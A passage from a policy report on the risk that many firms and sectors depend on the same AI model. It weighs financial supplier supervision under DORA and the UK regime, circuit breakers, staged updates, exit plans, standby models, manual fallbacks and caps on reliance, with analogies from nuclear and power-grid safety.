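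Nuclear plants have also avoided following their separation rules, often with permission. The NRC granted hundreds of exemptions from its fire rules, and some plants relied on workers to operate equipment by hand during a fire instead of protecting the equipment's cables. In the early 1990s, tests showed that Thermo-Lag, a fire-barrier material that dozens of reactors used to keep equipment separate, burned through sooner than it was rated to, so those reactors all had the same weakness. Gateways between sectors' AI systems could also share a weakness if one company supplied them all.

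Adding a second, different safety system increases equipment costs, and the system can also shut down the plant when nothing is wrong. If each system causes one needless shutdown every ten years, the plant will have about two in that time. A second AI model that can stop the first would likewise block some correct decisions.

### Supervising the suppliers that banks share

Financial regulators mostly let firms share suppliers and supervise the most important ones directly. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that regulators used these registers to start identifying suppliers whose failure would affect the whole financial system. No other sector in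 this report has a comparable record of which firms depend on which suppliers.

In November 2025 the regulators named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list also covers data centres, network companies and makers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). A lead overseer can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can be fined up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover each day, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

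If a supplier does not fix a serious problem, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service. This is a strong threat, but an order against a model that most banks relied on would itself be a common cause of failure, like the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

The UK's Critical Third Parties regime is similar. In July 2026, the Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four suppliers under the regime. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The regime lets regulators make and enforce rules specifically for these suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology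 providers*.

Neither list includes a company that specialises in AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*). AI companies had apparently expressed interest in joining. Some models may already be partly covered, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to them through their clouds. In the UK, coverage would depend on whether regulators counted the model as one of the supplier's systemic services.

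A UK designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The supplier has three months to make its case, and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide. A company can release several new models in that time, so it makes sense that the regime designates companies rather than individual models.

#### What supervision can prevent

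Supervision aims to make a shared supplier less likely to fail and quicker to recover. In the earlier five-sector example, separate models with a β of 0.6 cut the yearly chance of a joint failure from 1 to 0.6 per cent. Supervision would achieve the same if it made a single shared model 40 per cent less likely to fail. It would also reduce the expected number of sector failures, which separation did not. But both regimes are too new for anyone to know whether they make suppliers that much more reliable.

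Suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures at financial firms covered in the EU regulators' first annual report on such incidents, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). Firms would therefore still have had most of their incidents if no supplier had failed. However, one supplier's failure can affect many firms, so suppliers may account for a larger share of the failures that hit several firms at once.

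Supervision also does little to stop institutions that use the same system from reacting in the same way. BlackRock supplies its Aladdin investment platform to many financial institutions. If the platform worked perfectly but led them to sell the same assets at once, that might fall outside UK oversight. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* limits that oversight to the resilience of suppliers' services.

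Cecchetti and colleagues made a similar criticism of DORA in their report for the ESRB. They argue that the law covers critical suppliers only for their cloud services and does not address systemic risks those suppliers create. The first claim now looks too narrow, given the range of companies on the list and the officials' remarks in Paris. The second is more persuasive, because an AI model can be available all year and still give every bank the same bad advice.

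Most of the leading suppliers are also foreign. Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud companies. An EU inspector could not have kept Fable 5 on sale after the US government's order, so a European bank that relied on it would have needed another model.

Supervision probably costs little compared with training a separate model for each sector, but regulators have not settled who will pay for it. In November 2026, UK regulators asked for views on how to recover their costs, with responses due by 19 January 2027. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) also describes an earlier disagreement in which suppliers wanted to limit the cost of complying, while the firms that use them wanted more accountability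 and information.

### What regulators recommend for AI

Regulators' advice on AI has focused more on resilience, information and market safeguards than on requiring firms to use different models. Cecchetti and colleagues thought existing financial rules were "likely sufficient" if regulators adjusted them, but also wrote that the concentration of AI providers and the similarity of models "may require fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". These statements are easier to reconcile if existing rules can limit the damage from a shared AI failure but not prevent it.

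The best example is the circuit breaker, which halts trading when a price moves too far. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. Circuit breakers are one of the few measures here that deal directly with common response. They work the same way whether the sellers are people, copies of one model or five different models, and separating AI by sector would not replace them.

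Circuit breakers can reduce volatility once they halt trading, but Cecchetti and colleagues cite research finding that prices become more volatile as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely. Halts are also temporary, so prices could fall again if the same models produce the same outputs when trading resumes.

Other proposals in the same report are to require banks that use AI carelessly to hold extra capital, and to make AI providers bear some of the losses they cause. The second would give providers more reason to prevent failures that harm their customers. But courts would first need a way to decide who is legally responsible when an AI system makes a harmful decision, and a loss large enough to affect several sectors could bankrupt the provider before it paid.

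The European Central Bank's November 2026 paper called for better data and for changes to market safeguards and supervisors' abilities, according to EconoTimes. The need for better data is growing. In a speech that autumn, the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, discussed the risk that firms with similar models could react alike. By then, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks used generative AI (The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026)). In the UK, a regulators' survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of the systems that matter most to firms, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Neither figure measures how many firms use the same model.

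The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation between countries, took a lighter approach in its 2026 consultation, proposing 12 "sound practices" that firms can consider adopting, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. The Cyber Risk Institute replied that practices at individual firms may not be enough to address concentration and correlated behaviour, and encouraged the board to consider system-wide analysis. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary practices, because a bank can follow all 12 and still choose the same model as its competitors.

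In October 2026, bank supervisors were more worried about attacks and loss of control. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, used AI agents for cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

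Concern about foreign technology can reduce or increase the diversity of AI models. If US banks avoided Chinese models, they would have fewer independent alternatives to the leading American ones. But in July 2026 the ESRB called on the EU to expand its own AI capacity and expertise because so many of the top companies are based outside it, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). That could give European banks and hospitals another model to fall back on, provided its makers did not train it on the output of American models.

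### Five practical measures

A legislator could require precautions within each sector instead of separating the sectors. The table compares five such precautions with giving each sector its own provider.

| Measure | Failures it helps with | How it could be weakened | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate provider for each sector | Failures of one provider | Resale and licensing deals | Weaker or more expensive models | Mostly indirect |
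| Staged updates | Faulty updates | Emergency exceptions | Slower security fixes | Strong, from real outages |
| Tested exit plan | Lasting loss of a provider | Plans that exist only on paper | Tests and staff time | Limited |
| Second model from a different lineage | Outages and some shared flaws | A second model copied from the first | Testing and maintaining both | Moderate, from experiments |
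| Manual fallback | Any AI failure that staff notice | Job cuts and lost skills | Extra staff and practice | Moderate, mostly from other fields |
| Cap on reliance on one model | Too many users failing at once | Several brands that hide one model | Spare capacity | Only from other fields |

None of the five rules does much to stop contagion. An insurer's agent could send false records even to a hospital that had two models and a tested exit plan. Limits on connections between agents would therefore still be useful, just as nuclear plants need fire barriers as well as diverse equipment.

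#### Staged updates

The case for staged updates is the strongest, because a small first group would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty rule before it reached most customers. Staging an update within each sector is also better than giving it to one whole sector first. If 5 per cent of hospitals and 5 per cent of banks receive it on the first day and it fails, patients and customers can go elsewhere.

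Security is the main objection. In May 2026 the European Central Bank told banks to fix technology weaknesses faster because AI has shortened the time available, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026). A regulator could let urgent fixes go through all the stages in hours instead of days, but this would reduce the time testers have to notice a fault as well as the time attackers have.

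Staging works poorly for faults that can take years to appear, such as underestimated loan risks.

#### Tested exit plans

DORA requires firms to have an exit plan, setting out how they would move to another supplier, for technology that supports important functions. But in March 2026, euro area banks still had gaps in areas including planning for disruption, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). That October, the EU's banking regulator issued guidelines for large banks on what to do when an important supplier fails, according to Hodge's *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (2026).

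An exit plan helps when a provider goes bankrupt or withdraws permanently, but not during a four-hour outage, because changing models can take weeks or months. Its success also depends on other firms' plans. If 200 hospitals name the same substitute provider, it may not have enough computers to serve them all when they switch at once. A regulator would need to compare the plans, which no hospital can do itself.

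Some firms avoid the delay by using two suppliers all the time. Form3, a payment processor, runs its services on several clouds at once. EU clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, face pressure to use more than one cloud supplier, according to Alexander's *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (2026).

#### A second model

A hospital could keep a second AI model on standby. The second model should have a different lineage, meaning that neither model derives from the other and they share no base model or teacher. The voting experiments suggest that using different models protects against some shared errors, though much less than using truly independent ones would.

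Suppose the main model fails in a given year with probability p, a share β of those failures also disables the standby, and the switch to the standby otherwise goes wrong with probability f. Ignoring coincidences, the probability that the hospital ends up without AI is

p × (β + (1 − β) × f)

In an invented example where p is 1 per cent, β is 0.2 and f is 0.1, the result is 0.28 per cent. If the hospital never practises the switch and f rises to 0.5, the result is 0.6 per cent. Practising the switch can therefore matter as much as choosing a very different model. Anyone can measure f by switching models on a quiet day, but β is much harder to estimate.

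A standby model may cost the hospital little if it pays only for use. The greater expense is testing both models after every update and training staff to use them. The hospital must also know when to switch, so someone has to regularly compare the main model's answers with those of another model or a doctor.

#### A manual fallback

People can take over even if every AI model has the same flaw, as the operators at Salem did when the automatic shutdown failed, but they need to keep their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors at four centres in Poland detected precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. Other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall, but the result is a reason to have staff regularly work without AI.

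They also need enough colleagues. If AI lets ten people do the work of thirty, those ten can do only about a third of the work by hand, so the organisation must decide in advance which work to do first. People would be too slow to help with some tasks. A bank that screens thousands of payments a minute could instead fall back on simple rules, such as holding every large payment to a new account.

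#### Caps on reliance

A regulator could limit the share of a sector's work that depends on one model. A cap of 40 per cent would require each sector to use at least three models, so a fault in only one could never disable a whole sector.

To take over all the work of a failed model with a share c, the others would have to increase their output by

c ÷ (1 − c)

If a model with a 40 per cent share of a sector's work fails, the remaining models must handle 67 per cent more work to replace it. With a 25 per cent share, the increase is 33 per cent. A lower cap on each model's share therefore reduces the spare capacity a sector needs, but it requires more good models, and there may not be enough of them.

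Britain's electricity grid offers some evidence on such limits. Its rules cap the supply that a single fault can remove at 1,800 megawatts, and its operator keeps reserves to cover the largest single loss possible at the time. On 9 August 2019, it had about 1,000 megawatts in reserve. After a lightning strike, a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators disconnected almost together, removing nearly 1,900 megawatts. More than a million customers lost power, most of them for less than an hour. The limit was based on the assumption that large generators would not fail at the same time. A cap on AI models would fail in the same way if the models had a common weakness.

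Caps can also have exceptions that matter most in a crisis. Since 1994, US law has generally barred a bank from buying another if it would then hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. The limit does not apply to growth without acquisitions or to purchases of failing banks. JPMorgan Chase was already above 10 per cent when it bought the failing First Republic Bank in May 2023. There would be similar pressure to make an exception to a cap on AI if one provider collapsed and only the largest remaining provider could take its customers.
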